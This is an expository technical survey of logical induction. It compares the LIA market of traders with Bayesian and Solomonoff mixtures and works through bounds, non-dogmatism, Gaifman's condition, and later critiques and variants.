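Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as combining Solomonoff's pool of experts with Gaifman's goal of assigning coherent probabilities to all statements of a language. Their algorithm, LIA, starts with as little information as Solomonoff's predictor. If a theorem prover numbers the statements of arithmetic, LIA receives only facts such as "number 8517 is false" and "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", and must infer from these how the statements are related.

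According to "Logical Induction", the main difference from Solomonoff induction is that the experts are small, in that a trader does not have to forecast the outcomes itself. For example, the trader that brought the prices of A and "not A" into line had no forecast for either statement, so a mixture would have had no forecast from it to average.

| | Bayesian mixture | Solomonoff's mixture | LIA |
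|---|---|---|---|
| Members | N chosen forecasters | All hypotheses that a program can approximate from below | All efficiently computable traders |
| What they can use | Past outcomes and past forecasts | Earlier bits | Whatever they have time to calculate, past prices, and today's prices through a continuous formula |
| What sets their influence | Starting weight and past accuracy | Program length and past accuracy | Place in the list, budget, and the size of their trades |
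| Feedback needed | Each outcome before the next forecast | Each bit before the next forecast | Proofs, which may come at any time or never |
| Guarantee | Regret of at most ln N in log loss | Regret of at most K ln 2 in log loss | No efficient trader makes unlimited profits at limited risk |
| Computable? | Yes, if the forecasters are | No | Yes, but extremely slowly |

In LIA, each trader's own formula determines how much it stakes on each statement, whereas in a neural mixture of experts, a gate determines how much weight each expert gets. A trader with nothing to contribute on a statement stakes nothing.

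Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest a variant in which traders don't see the prices. A trader instead draws random truth values for statements, using the market's probabilities, and bets based on those draws.

### Turning a forecaster into a trader

The guarantees in the last two columns look very different, but a short calculation recovers much of the expert-advice guarantee from the logical induction criterion. Suppose that one yes-or-no question comes up each day and its answer arrives before the next question. Let f be a forecaster's probability of yes, p the market's price, and y the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A trader starts with $1, and when its wealth is W it buys

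W(f − p)/2

shares, or sells that many if the number is negative. Each share gains y − p, so the day's trade multiplies the trader's wealth by 1 + u, where

u = (f − p)(y − p)/2.

Since u is never below −1/2, the trader never loses more than half its wealth in a day.

Now let d be the market's squared loss on that day minus the forecaster's. Multiplying out the squares gives

d = (p − y)² − (f − y)² = 2(f − p)(y − p) − (f − p)²,

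and therefore u = d/4 + (f − p)²/4. Because (y − p)² is at most 1, u² is at most (f − p)²/4. The inequality ln(1 + u) ≥ u − u² holds for every u between −1/2 and 1/2, so

ln(1 + u) ≥ d/4.

Let E be the sum of d over all days so far, which is the market's total squared loss minus the forecaster's. Adding up the daily inequalities shows that the trader has at least exp(E/4) dollars.

For example, suppose the price stays at 0.5, the forecaster always says 0.8, and the answer is yes on 80 of the first 100 days. The market loses 0.25 a day, or 25 in total. The forecaster loses 80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 16. E is therefore 25 − 16 = 9, and the trader has at least exp(2.25) dollars, or about $9.50. It actually has about $68, because each yes multiplies its wealth by 1.075 and each no by 0.925. If the pattern continues for 1,000 days, the guaranteed amount is $5.9 billion.

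The trader can never lose more than its first dollar. If E had no upper limit, the trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor E must stay below some constant for as long as the questions continue. E has no lower limit, and the market may do much better than the forecaster.

The same result is impossible for log loss. A price of 0 for a statement that turns out to be true makes the log loss infinite, and the logical induction criterion allows any finite number of such mistakes. Under squared loss, each one adds at most 1 to the total loss.

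### When the argument applies

The trader obeys the continuity rule, because W is the product of the factors 1 + (f − p)(y − p)/2 from earlier days, and today's trade varies continuously with today's price. A fast program must be able to produce f. Calculating W also requires the earlier answers, and the deductive process must have listed them. Otherwise the trader could have lost its old bets in some plausible world.

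The result requires the answers to be known quickly, which limits what it adds for mathematics. If a program can work out the answer to question n on day n + 1 in polynomial time, it can also do so on day n, since a polynomial in n + 1 is a polynomial in n. That program is a perfect forecaster. E measured against it is the market's total squared loss, so this loss stays bounded and the prices converge to the right answers. The comparison with the constant forecast of 0.8 therefore becomes irrelevant in the long run.

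The bound is more useful when nobody can calculate the answers ahead of time. One case is outside data. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework does not depend on logic, and that the statements could instead be about the bits of a webcam image. If traders can read the past bits, the argument applies and the market does nearly as well as every fast forecaster. Another case is a series of questions asked on days very far apart, such as days 4, 16 and 65,536. A program may then have time to answer each question before the next one comes up, but not on the day it comes up.

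### The cost of a low place in the list

For LIA, one can put a number on the constant. Suppose that the trader is number k in LIA's list and that its program makes it start with $1 on day k or later. Its net worth always stays above −$1, so Budgeter leaves the copy with a $1 budget unchanged. That copy can be at most 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars ahead, which gives

exp(E/4) ≤ 1 + 6 × 2^k, and so E ≤ 2.77k + 7.2, approximately.

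The limit on E is about 63 for the 20th trader and about 2,780 for the 1,000th. Like the bound for a mixture, it is a constant times the logarithm of 1 over the starting weight, but LIA's weights fall so fast that the logarithm grows in proportion to k. By contrast, an equally weighted mixture of 1,000 forecasters that announces the plain average has a regret of at most 13.8 under squared loss.

A 100-bit program may be around place 2^100, where the limit on E is about 3.5 × 10^30. The limit is this large mostly because of the choice of weights. If TradingFirm used 1/(k(k+1)) instead of 2^(−k), which the proof also allows, the limit would fall to about 62 for the 1,000th trader and about 560 for the trader at place 2^100. But that trader would still not start until day 2^100 unless LIA also admitted traders sooner.

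### Late answers

The argument still works if every answer comes a fixed d days late. In that case, d + 1 traders can take turns, each keeping its own share of E bounded, and the limit on E is roughly d + 1 times as large. Kusum proves something similar for the reflective predictor. When a forecast concerns the next m bits together, its outcome takes m rounds to arrive, and the bound on the total squared error is slightly more than m times as large.

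If the delays grow without limit, so does the number of traders needed, and the proof no longer gives a bound. No better proof could give one, because in the coin example a market that correctly prices every flip at 0.5 is 166.75 behind the heads gambler after the fourth coin, and later lucky flips will keep raising E.

A trader that follows the gambler can't profit from this lead, for the same reason that traders could not exploit the clusters of statements that are either all true or all false.

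This seems to be the right result, since no one could have set better prices. But it means that when answers come late, logical induction gives no bound on total loss relative to the best forecaster.

### Forecasters that see the price

The forecast f may itself depend on the market's price, as long as it does so continuously. This allows forecasters that have no place in an ordinary mixture, such as one that always says "the price plus 0.1". While prices are below 0.9, such a forecaster gains on the market, on average, by

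0.2 × (average of y − p) − 0.01

a day. If outcomes exceeded prices by more than 0.05 on average, day after day, E would grow without limit. With 0.02 in place of 0.1, the same argument rules out a lasting average error above 0.01. So when answers are prompt, the market has to be calibrated in order to keep up with forecasters that copy it and add a small correction.

Kusum uses the same method, and even the same inequality for ln(1 + u), to prove that the reflective predictor is calibrated. The comparison hypothesis multiplies the predictor's probability for each possible bit x by

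1 + c·w(p)·(x − p),

where p is the predictor's probability of a 1, w(p) is a weight between 0 and 1 that selects certain forecasts, such as those near 0.8, and c is a small number. The reflective pool contains this hypothesis, so its advantage in log loss can't exceed some constant B. It follows that the size of the weighted average error is at most

B/(cS) + c,

where S is the total weight so far, provided that the same B also covers the hypothesis with −c. If B is 100, S is 10,000 and c is 0.1, the limit is 0.2. If S is a million and c is 0.01, it is 0.02, assuming that B is still 100.

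As S grows, the average error therefore tends to zero on every sequence of bits. The calibration theorems for logical inductors guarantee this only when answers come soon enough. Kusum attributes the difference to the setting, in which the predictor sees each bit before forecasting the next.

### Comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

A logical inductor can predict bits even if nobody tells it any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each of which may be true or false, and about which the axioms say nothing. The probability of the string 011 is then the limiting price of "b₁ is false, b₂ is true and b₃ is true". Writing P∞(x) for this limit, they prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that

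P∞(x) ≥ C·M(x)

for every finite string x, where M is the universal semimeasure. In other words, the limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's mixture.

The proof uses a series of traders, each of which spends at most $1 in total:

1. Trader k calculates rising estimates of M(x). It buys shares in "the sequence begins with x" whenever their price is below the estimate divided by 2(k + 1).
2. Suppose that k is 9, M(x) is 1/1,000 and the price is 1/20,000. A dollar buys 20,000 shares. According to M, each is worth a tenth of a cent on average, so together they are worth $20.
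3. If the limiting prices did not dominate M, then for every k some string would stay cheap enough for trader k to go on buying. The average value of its shares according to M would reach at least k + 1 dollars.
4. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so there is some sequence of bits for which the shares pay at least k + 1 dollars. The axioms rule out no sequence, so this one occurs in a plausible world, where trader k is at least k dollars ahead.

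Each of these traders has limited gains, but a single trader can combine their trades. If it copies trader 4's trades at half size, trader 16's at a quarter, trader 64's at an eighth and so on, it risks at most $1 in total. Its possible gains are at least $2, $4, $8 and so on without limit, minus that dollar, so it would exploit the market.

M does not in turn dominate the limiting prices. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues number all programs and consider "answer sheets" for them. Bit i of a correct sheet is 0 if program i outputs 0, 1 if it outputs 1, and either value if it does anything else. A program can list these requirements as the other programs halt. A logical inductor gives positive probability to all the requirements on any such list holding together, as long as the list is consistent, but M gives the set of correct sheets probability 0.

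Suppose instead that M gave the correct sheets a total probability of 0.5. Then some finite set of strings would cover all of these sheets and have a total probability of at most 0.6. To fill in bit i, a program could run the approximation of M until it had found a weight of 0.4 on continuations of these strings that include bit i, and then choose the value with more weight. If that value were wrong, the wrong continuations would weigh at least 0.2 and the correct ones 0.5, for a total of at least 0.7, which exceeds the 0.6 bound. So the program would fill in a complete sheet correctly. An argument much like Putnam's shows that no program can do this.

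The result also shows another problem with cousin_it's proposal to update the universal prior on the theorems of arithmetic. The probability that M gives to all the theorems so far tends to zero as the list grows. Conditional probabilities are ratios of these shrinking probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that such ratios may not be well behaved.

LIA is computable, but only its limiting prices dominate the uncomputable M, and no program can compute those prices. Putnam's argument applies to the prices on any particular day, so a program that runs LIA can generate bits on which LIA loses at least 0.25 every time. This does not contradict the bound on E, because a forecaster that predicts these bits has to run LIA, which takes more than polynomial time.

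### Occam bounds

Solomonoff's weights reappear in a bound on the prices of single statements. Let κ(A) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print the statement A. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that the limiting price of A is

- at least C × 2^(−κ(A)) if the axioms do not refute A,
- at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(A)) if the axioms do not prove A.

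These are called the Occam bounds because they keep the probabilities of simpler statements further from 0 and 1. For the lower bound, trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of any statement A that costs less than 2^(−κ(A))/(k + 1). It spends at most 2^(−κ(A)) dollars on each statement, and at most $1 in total because the values of 2^(−κ(A)) sum to no more than 1. If the bound failed for every constant C, then for every k the trader would at some point hold k + 1 shares of a statement that is true in some plausible world. It would be at least k dollars ahead in that world, and combining the traders again gives a contradiction.

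For a statement with κ(A) = 100, the lower bound is about C × 10^(−30), which is too small to be a useful probability. The price can be much higher, for example if the statement belongs to a simple sequence. In logical induction these numbers only limit where a price can settle, whereas in Solomonoff's mixture they are the starting weights of whole hypotheses, and evidence can increase them enormously.

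### Conditional prices

A Bayesian mixture learns by conditioning, so its forecast after an observation equals the conditional probability it gave beforehand. For a logical inductor, the conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be incoherent. For example, if "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12.

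Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices given B form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added. The proof turns a bet at conditional prices into a bet at ordinary ones. Suppose that "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 30 cents, so the conditional price of A given B is 40 cents. A trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.4 shares of B, for a net cost of zero. If B is false, neither side owes anything. If B is true, the trader gains 60 cents when A is true and loses 40 cents when A is false, as if it had bought A for 40 cents. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original ones.

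All the long-run theorems therefore hold for the conditional prices too. But when the deductive process lists B, the next day's price of A need not equal the previous day's price of A given B, so in that sense logical induction is only approximately Bayesian.

### Why there are no deadlines

The bounds for mixtures are explicit. With 1,000 forecasters, total regret under log loss is at most 6.9, so after 1,000 rounds it averages less than 0.007 a round. A logical inductor has no comparable bound for a single conjecture, because no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day by which its price must be close to 1.

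The proof that convergence times are uncomputable requires only that a program can compute the prices, that the price of every theorem tends to 1, and that the limiting price of every other statement is below 1. The result therefore applies to any method with these properties. A method can avoid the problem by giving up the last property. For example, it could price every statement at 1 until somebody refutes it. Every theorem would then have the right price from the first day, but many statements that are not theorems would also stay at 1.

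The number of mistakes can still be bounded. Suppose the 20th trader in LIA's list is programmed with the day on which the deductive process lists a certain theorem, and from then on buys a share whenever the price is 0.95 or less. Each purchase gains at least 5 cents without risk. The trader's winnings can't exceed about $6.3 million, so it can buy on at most about 126 million days, though nobody can say when the last one will be.

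Solomonoff's bound has the same limitation, because it limits the number of bad forecasts but not when they occur. The lack of deadlines therefore comes mostly from asking about statements that may never be settled, and less from a weakness of markets relative to mixtures.

### Is every logical inductor a market?

LIA uses a market, but it is only one way to satisfy the criterion. John Wentworth argued in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019) that the market is more than a convenient construction. His theorem is that for every logical inductor there is a market that contains all the polynomial-time traders and has exactly the same prices. He compares this to the aim of showing that every sensible decision-maker can be described as maximizing expected utility.

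The proof adds one trader, M, which takes the other side of everyone else's trades. In the earlier example, two forecasters together bought 0.525 − 0.75p shares, and the market cleared at 0.7. For the market to clear at 0.6 instead, M must sell 0.075 shares. M can produce any price this way, so the theorem would be trivial without budgets. If 70% of such statements are true and the price is 0.6 every day, M loses 0.75 cents a day on average, and a budget of $1 runs out after about 133 days. M can keep trading forever on a finite budget only if the other traders' gains are limited, which the criterion guarantees.

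In the comments on *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a reader objected that LIA itself has no trader on the other side. The reader added that one could balance every polynomial-time trader with its opposite, which also runs in polynomial time. But if the opposites cancel the trades at every price, every price clears the market, so the market does not determine prices. M has to be chosen to fit prices that are already known. The theorem therefore describes which price sequences are logical inductors, but it gives no new way to compute them. Wentworth notes that it also does not mean that every logical inductor works by simulating a market.

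Kusum's representation theorem for the reflective predictor calls for similar caution. Kusum proves that one can choose a dominating predictor so that the pool consists of exactly the hypotheses that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. But the forecasts contain the whole pool only because Kusum stores the hypotheses' probabilities in them, after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Each probability q becomes a forecast of (1 + q)/3. Any sequence begins with at most one of these strings, so the change adds at most ln 3, or about 1.10, to the log loss.

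### Traders as incomplete models

Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), as Kusum describes it, defines an incomplete model as a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. For example, the rule "each even bit repeats the bit before it" corresponds to the set of all distributions that obey the rule, whatever probabilities they assign to the odd bits. A forecaster in an ordinary mixture has to pick one distribution from this set, so it has to make up forecasts for the odd bits, and these count towards its score.

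Kosoy proved that for any countable family of incomplete models that meets certain conditions, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge with probability 1 to every correct model in the family. Kusum's theorem about rules that give a range for the next bit covers a narrower class of models, but it applies to a Solomonoff-style predictor and bounds the total error.

The trader from the calculation above can also represent such a range. If a rule puts the probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the forecast f equals the price when the price is inside the range and the nearer end otherwise. At a price of 0.7 the trader does nothing. At 0.5 it acts on a forecast of 0.6 and buys W/20 shares. Because f is a continuous function of the price, the bound on E applies to it when answers are prompt.

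Kosoy's account is probably more informative than Wentworth's for a comparison with expert mixtures, because it explains why a pool of traders can learn the repetition rule when a pool of complete forecasters might not. The rule's trader bets only on the even bits, so it can't lose money on the odd bits.

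## Statements that no proof settles

Some statements are independent of the axioms, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The deductive process never lists such a statement A or its negation, so on every day A is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. A's price converges, as every price does, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its limit is strictly between 0 and 1, a property they call non-dogmatism.

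The proof that the limit is above 0 uses a trader with one dollar. The trader spends 50 cents on A when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, 12.5 cents when it falls below 12.5 cents, and so on. Each purchase buys at least one share. If the price tended to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for $1 in total, and its wealth would grow without bound in the worlds where A is true. No proof ever rules out those worlds, so the trader would exploit the market. The same trader, betting on "not A", shows that the limit is below 1.

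The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything that logic does not settle. Bayesians need the rule because conditioning cannot move a probability away from 0 or 1. A logical inductor may break the rule on any particular day. For example, it might assign a price of $1 to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but its traders will eventually bring that price down. The theorem does not determine where between 0 and 1 the price of an independent statement settles, and different logical inductors can settle on different values.

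Guaranteeing a whole theory a positive probability takes a stronger result. ZFC, the standard set theory, has infinitely many axioms. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the first n would all be true with probability 2^(−n), so the whole theory would have probability 0. The Occam bounds don't exclude this, because the bound for the first n axioms together shrinks as n grows. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list some statements that are jointly consistent with the axioms, their limiting prices all stay above one fixed positive number. The proof uses a variant of the one-dollar trader. If some of these prices came arbitrarily close to 0, the trader could spend 50 cents on one statement, 25 cents on a cheaper one and so on, and every share would pay in a world where all the listed statements are true.

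### The consistency of arithmetic

Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. If its axioms are true of the whole numbers, it cannot prove itself inconsistent either. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is therefore an independent statement, and a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of it.

The market does come to price every finite version near 1. Let C(k) be the statement "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has k or fewer symbols". Peano arithmetic proves each C(k), since one can check every text of up to k symbols. For any computable function f, a program can write down C(f(n)) quickly, because it needs only the definition of f and the number n. By provability induction, the price of C(f(n)) on day n tends to 1. With f(n) = 10^n, the statement for day 20 covers proofs of up to 10^20 symbols, and f may grow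 much faster. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that tries a new method of finding a contradiction on each input. The day-n price of the statement that the nth attempt succeeds tends to 0, however long the attempt would take to run.

The same holds for any other consistent theory, including ones stronger than Peano arithmetic, such as ZFC if it is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues call this unimpressive by itself, because a method that assumed every theory to be consistent until someone found a contradiction would do as well. But that method would be wrong about an inconsistent theory until the contradiction was found. If a program can quickly list a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. Provability induction applies here too, because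 each contradiction proves that its theory is inconsistent.

Suppose that a share in "Peano arithmetic is consistent" costs 60 cents, and a trader who is sure of the statement buys one every day. The deductive process lists C(1), C(2), C(3) and so on, but no number of these statements proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so there is always a plausible world in which all the listed statements are true and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. In that world the trader loses another 60 cents every day. Its losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market.

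Such a world is strange but consistent with the axioms. It contains a "proof" of a contradiction whose length is greater than every ordinary number. Logicians call such lengths nonstandard numbers, and Peano arithmetic cannot rule them out. Adding consistency as a new axiom would bring its price to 1, but the enlarged theory could not prove its own consistency, so the problem would return.

### Programs that never halt

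Consistency is a special case of a question about programs. A program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic halts exactly if there is one, and the prices of other statements about halting follow the same pattern. For a sequence of programs that another program can quickly list:

- If all of them halt, the price of "the nth program halts" tends to 1 on day n, because running the program proves it.
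- If the axioms prove that none of them halts, this price tends to 0.
- If none of them halts, with or without a proof, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for every computable f, because a finite run refutes each of these statements.

A program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, the program never halts, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that either. The day-n price of "it halts within 2^(2^n) steps" tends to 0 as n grows, but the price of "it halts" converges to a value above 0, perhaps 5 cents.

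### Gaifman's condition

Those 5 cents may seem too many, since every instance of the conjecture would be a theorem. In 1964 Gaifman proposed that belief in "for all x, ψ(x)" should approach certainty as the reasoner confirms all the instances ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. For coherent probabilities, the condition says that

P(for all x, ψ(x)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)) as n grows.

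If the axioms prove every instance, the right-hand side is 1. Consistency would then have probability 1, so a logical inductor violates the condition.

Like logical induction, any other computable method whose probabilities are coherent for Peano arithmetic in the limit must violate Gaifman's condition.

1. If a finite calculation can check a statement, Peano arithmetic proves or refutes it. P is therefore 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
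2. Now put "for all x" in front of such statements. If every instance is true, each has probability 1, and the condition gives the general statement probability 1. If one instance is false, it has probability 0, and so does the general statement.
3. "There exists an x" works the same way, because it means "not for all x, not". Adding quantifiers one at a time shows that P is 1 for every truth of arithmetic and 0 for every falsehood.
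4. Because a program computes the prices, arithmetic can express a statement L that means "from some day on, the price of L is below 0.5". If L is true, its price tends to 1, so L is false. If L is false, its price tends to 0, so L is true.

The last step is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The statement χ ("my price today is below 0.5") posed a similar problem, but its price could settle near 0.5. That is impossible here because Gaifman's condition forces every limit to 0 or 1.

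This argument assumes full coherence, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski (2013) proved that a computable, non-dogmatic method cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition even if it only has to be coherent in a very weak sense. Marcus Hutter and others proposed a probability distribution in the same year, and Sawin and Demski's result rules out any computable approximation to it.

### Probabilities that arithmetic cannot define

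Putnam wanted a formal theory of induction to have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and to assign probabilities that a learning machine could use. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) take the first demand to mean that the language must at least include arithmetic. They show that two common assumptions then lead to probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define, and therefore that no program can compute.

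One assumption is a fixed domain. In Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, every possible world contains exactly the ordinary whole numbers, and worlds differ only in empirical matters, such as which observed swans are white. This is natural if "all swans are white" means that the first observed swan is white, the second is white, and so on. But every truth of arithmetic holds in all these worlds and therefore has probability 1, so Tarski's theorem applies.

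Gaifman and Snir knew this, and proposed to count a probability function as definable if arithmetic can define its values for quantifier-free empirical statements, since these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues find this unsatisfying because it means giving up on defining the probabilities of mathematical statements, and the reason for including arithmetic was to have probabilities for more complex statements.

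Gaifman's condition is the other assumption, and Mercier and colleagues prove that it follows from a fixed domain. If every individual has a name, then "something is F" is true in exactly the worlds where "a is F" is true for some name a. Its probability is therefore the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer "or" statements. Even without a fixed domain, when worlds may contain nonstandard numbers, the condition still makes probability equal to truth, essentially by steps 1 to 3 above.

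Their weaker framework drops both assumptions and requires only coherence. Some coherent probability functions are computable in the limit, as Solomonoff's forecasts are. One construction goes through all statements in a fixed order:

1. Start with the theorems of Peano arithmetic.
2. Accept each statement unless the ones accepted so far refute it, in which case accept its negation.
3. Give every accepted statement probability 1 and every other statement probability 0.

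A program can approximate this by assuming that no refutation exists and redoing its later choices if it finds one. Evidence cannot change probabilities of 0 and 1, so Mercier and colleagues average several such functions that start from different empirical assumptions. If the functions that accept "the first swan is white" have a total weight of 0.7, the statement gets probability 0.7, and observing the swan changes the probabilities of other statements.

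However, no program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic directly. If one could, a second program could go through all statements and choose A or "not A" for each, keeping the joint probability of its choices so far positive. At least one choice always works, and the program can find one by computing both probabilities more and more precisely until one is clearly above 0. It would thereby compute a completion of Peano arithmetic. A program could then fill in the "answer sheets" from the comparison with Solomonoff's predictor by checking, for each i, whether the completion includes "program i outputs 0", but no program can fill them in.

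Approximating the probabilities only from below would not help, because a lower bound on the probability of "not A" gives an upper bound on the probability of A. Mercier and colleagues conclude that probabilities computable only in the limit are useless in practice, because we never know whether an estimate is too high or too low. They contrast this with large-sample statistics, which has guarantees on how fast estimates converge.

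The limiting prices of a logical inductor are also coherent and computable in the limit, so by this theorem no program can compute them. Each day's prices are computable, which is possible because they are not fully coherent. The criticism applies to the limiting prices, since convergence times are uncomputable, but seems too harsh for the daily ones. In the construction above, a theorem whose negation comes earlier in the order has an estimate of 0 until its proof is found. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns to give high prices to simple sequences of theorems long before their proofs are found.

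Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logic, perhaps one defined over "impossible worlds" that may contain contradictions. They don't discuss logical induction, but its plausible worlds fit that description fairly well, since they may contradict arithmetic until the deductive process rules them out.

### Betting through a game

Another approach changes what the tickets pay. A ticket on "this program halts" can pay $1 when the program halts. For "this program never halts", the buyer can receive the dollar immediately and return it if the program halts. No finite search can confirm or refute the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every x there is a y greater than x such that y and y + 2 are both prime, so neither method works for it.

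Tickets that pay on proof would only forecast provability. Logical induction avoids this with its plausible worlds, but *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* still finds three faults with it:

- It does not use the structure of quantified statements, so it says nothing about how P(x) relates to "there exists an x such that P(x)".
- It takes the axioms as given. Ideally, a market would come to trust Peano arithmetic because traders who rely on it make money.
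- It is hard to extend beyond formal logic to statements about the world.

The axioms prove that P(7) implies "there exists an x such that P(x)", so a logical inductor's prices come to respect that implication, and the first complaint is partly overstated. The prices are not guaranteed to respect the step from all the instances to the general statement, and no computable method can guarantee that step together with coherence in the limit.

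Checking statements on a growing finite window doesn't repair this. On day t, a ticket on "there is an x such that for all y, P(x, y)" would be worth $1 if the statement holds for numbers up to t. If P(x, y) is "x is at least y", the statement is false, because no number is at least as large as every other. The ticket would still be worth $1 every day, because x can be t. The paper proves that no computable payment scheme can work for all statements with four alternating quantifiers. The claim that a ticket's value converges to $1 can be written with only three, so it can't match the truth of every statement with four.

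The paper therefore proposes a ticket that entitles its holder to play a game, adapted from one by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. For a "there exists" statement, the holder chooses a finite set of numbers to try. For a "for all" statement, the opponent chooses a finite set to test. They continue until no quantifiers are left, and then a calculation decides who gets the dollar. With the twin prime conjecture, the opponent might choose x = 1,000, and the holder could win by answering y = 1,019, since 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime. A "there exists" ticket is thus an option to exchange it for a ticket on a finite "or" statement of the holder's choice.

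Traders in this market are programs that run in polynomial time, and each can spend only its own money. The market matches bets on a statement with bets on its negation, so the two prices add up to $1. Each trader submits a separate demand for each statement, so finding the prices is much easier than in LIA and requires no fixed-point theorem.

The main theorem is that the price of a statement tends to $1 if some program can win the statement's game against every program that plays the other side. The twin prime conjecture, if true, is such a statement, because a program can search for the next pair. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is another. The opponent names some proof lengths, a finite check finds no contradiction, and the holder wins. The game market's price for consistency therefore tends to $1, while a logical inductor's price does not. However, the proof of the theorem is a few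 lines long and doesn't deal with an opponent who passes forever, which the rules seem to allow.

The theorem also doesn't cover the prices of some simple true statements, such as "for every program p there is a number t such that if p ever halts, it halts within t steps". Peano arithmetic proves this statement, so its price in a logical inductor tends to 1. But a program that could always name a suitable t would solve the halting problem, so no program can win the game against every opponent. Because of this gap, the paper calls its result "somewhat weak". It also notes that the limiting prices can't be probabilities in the usual sense. In a real market, the price would also depend on how much each side has to spend on computing its moves.

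This notion of truth is close to constructivism, the view that claiming that something exists requires a method for finding it. *Market Logic I* makes the related objection that logical induction assumes classical logic and so gives no evidence for it. It also mentions an unpublished version by Sam Eisenstat that uses intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructivism. In that version, the prices of A and "not A" need not add up to 1, but their prices conditional on "A or not A" do.

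### Holding the limiting prices constant

The writer Diffractor raised a different objection in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*. If someone could use a logical inductor's limiting prices on every day from the start, a simple trader would exploit them.

The trader works through every statement of the form "the sequence begins with 011", where the sequence is b₁, b₂, b₃, … and the axioms don't constrain any of these symbols. Each day, it sells what it holds and buys $1 worth of shares in the next statement. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and can never be more than $1 in debt. The prices of the 1,048,576 statements that specify the first 20 bits add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than about a millionth of a dollar. When the trader reaches that statement, its dollar buys over a million shares, which are worth over a million dollars in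 a world where the statement is true. Always choosing the cheaper next bit gives a single infinite sequence for which the trader's holdings reach values with no upper limit.

If prices still move, the trader cannot count on selling for what it paid, so the argument does not apply to an actual logical inductor. Diffractor first built the example from statements about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. A commenter pointed out that some of these statements imply others, so not every combination of truth values is possible. Self-referential statements can replace them.

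Diffractor concluded that the criterion is too strong, because it restricts how prices approach their limit rather than the limit itself, and suggested two ways to weaken it. One is to count a trader's gains only if they are unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability. The sequence in the example has probability 0, and no program can list its bits. The other is to require that the trader's net worth tend to infinity, since the trader in the example is usually down $1 and only occasionally far ahead. The same commenter sketched an argument that the second change would not help. A trader could buy and keep a share in each of a series of longer and longer "and" statements, paying at most half as much each time. In a world where they are all true, its net worth would tend to infinity.

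Demski found the result puzzling but did not consider it a serious problem. It presumably seems wrong because learning should lead towards a state of greatest knowledge, and logical inductors do have a property of this kind: they come to trust their future prices more than their present ones. Demski also described unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. As he recalled the theorem, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. If so, the weaker criterion admits new methods only when they are tailored to a particular deductive process. One example is constant prices that are right about every theorem of Peano arithmetic, which someone could set only by already knowing the theorems.

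## Acting on the probabilities and computing them cheaply

A program could use a logical inductor's prices to decide what to calculate next, or what to do before it has finished calculating. The 2016 paper gives no guarantee for either use, and LIA would be far too slow for both. Later work has tried to fill these gaps, mostly with theory.

### Choosing what to think about

A user cannot make LIA focus its computation on a particular statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a program with this ability would spend its time on related statements, such as those that might imply or refute the conjecture. To choose among them, it would presumably need to estimate how much each calculation would improve its answer and how long it would take. *Logical Induction* gives no method for making these estimates. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential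 Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also criticizes the theory for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

The proofs and traders may arrive in any computable order, so a user could steer LIA to some extent by putting those about number theory first, for example. But the user would have to judge what is relevant, and LIA would still have to assign probabilities to every sentence its traders mention.

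Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a separate program that allocates computing time, using a partly trained inductor to identify facts that are likely to be related to the conjecture. The program would train the inductor further when that seemed the best use of computing time. They call these ideas "purely speculative".

Answering even a single question with LIA takes a lot of computation. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, a LessWrong post, gives two reasons. A trader's order for one statement may depend on the price of any other, so LIA has to compute all of a day's prices together. Budgeter also needs to account for everything a trader has staked to calculate what the trader can still afford.

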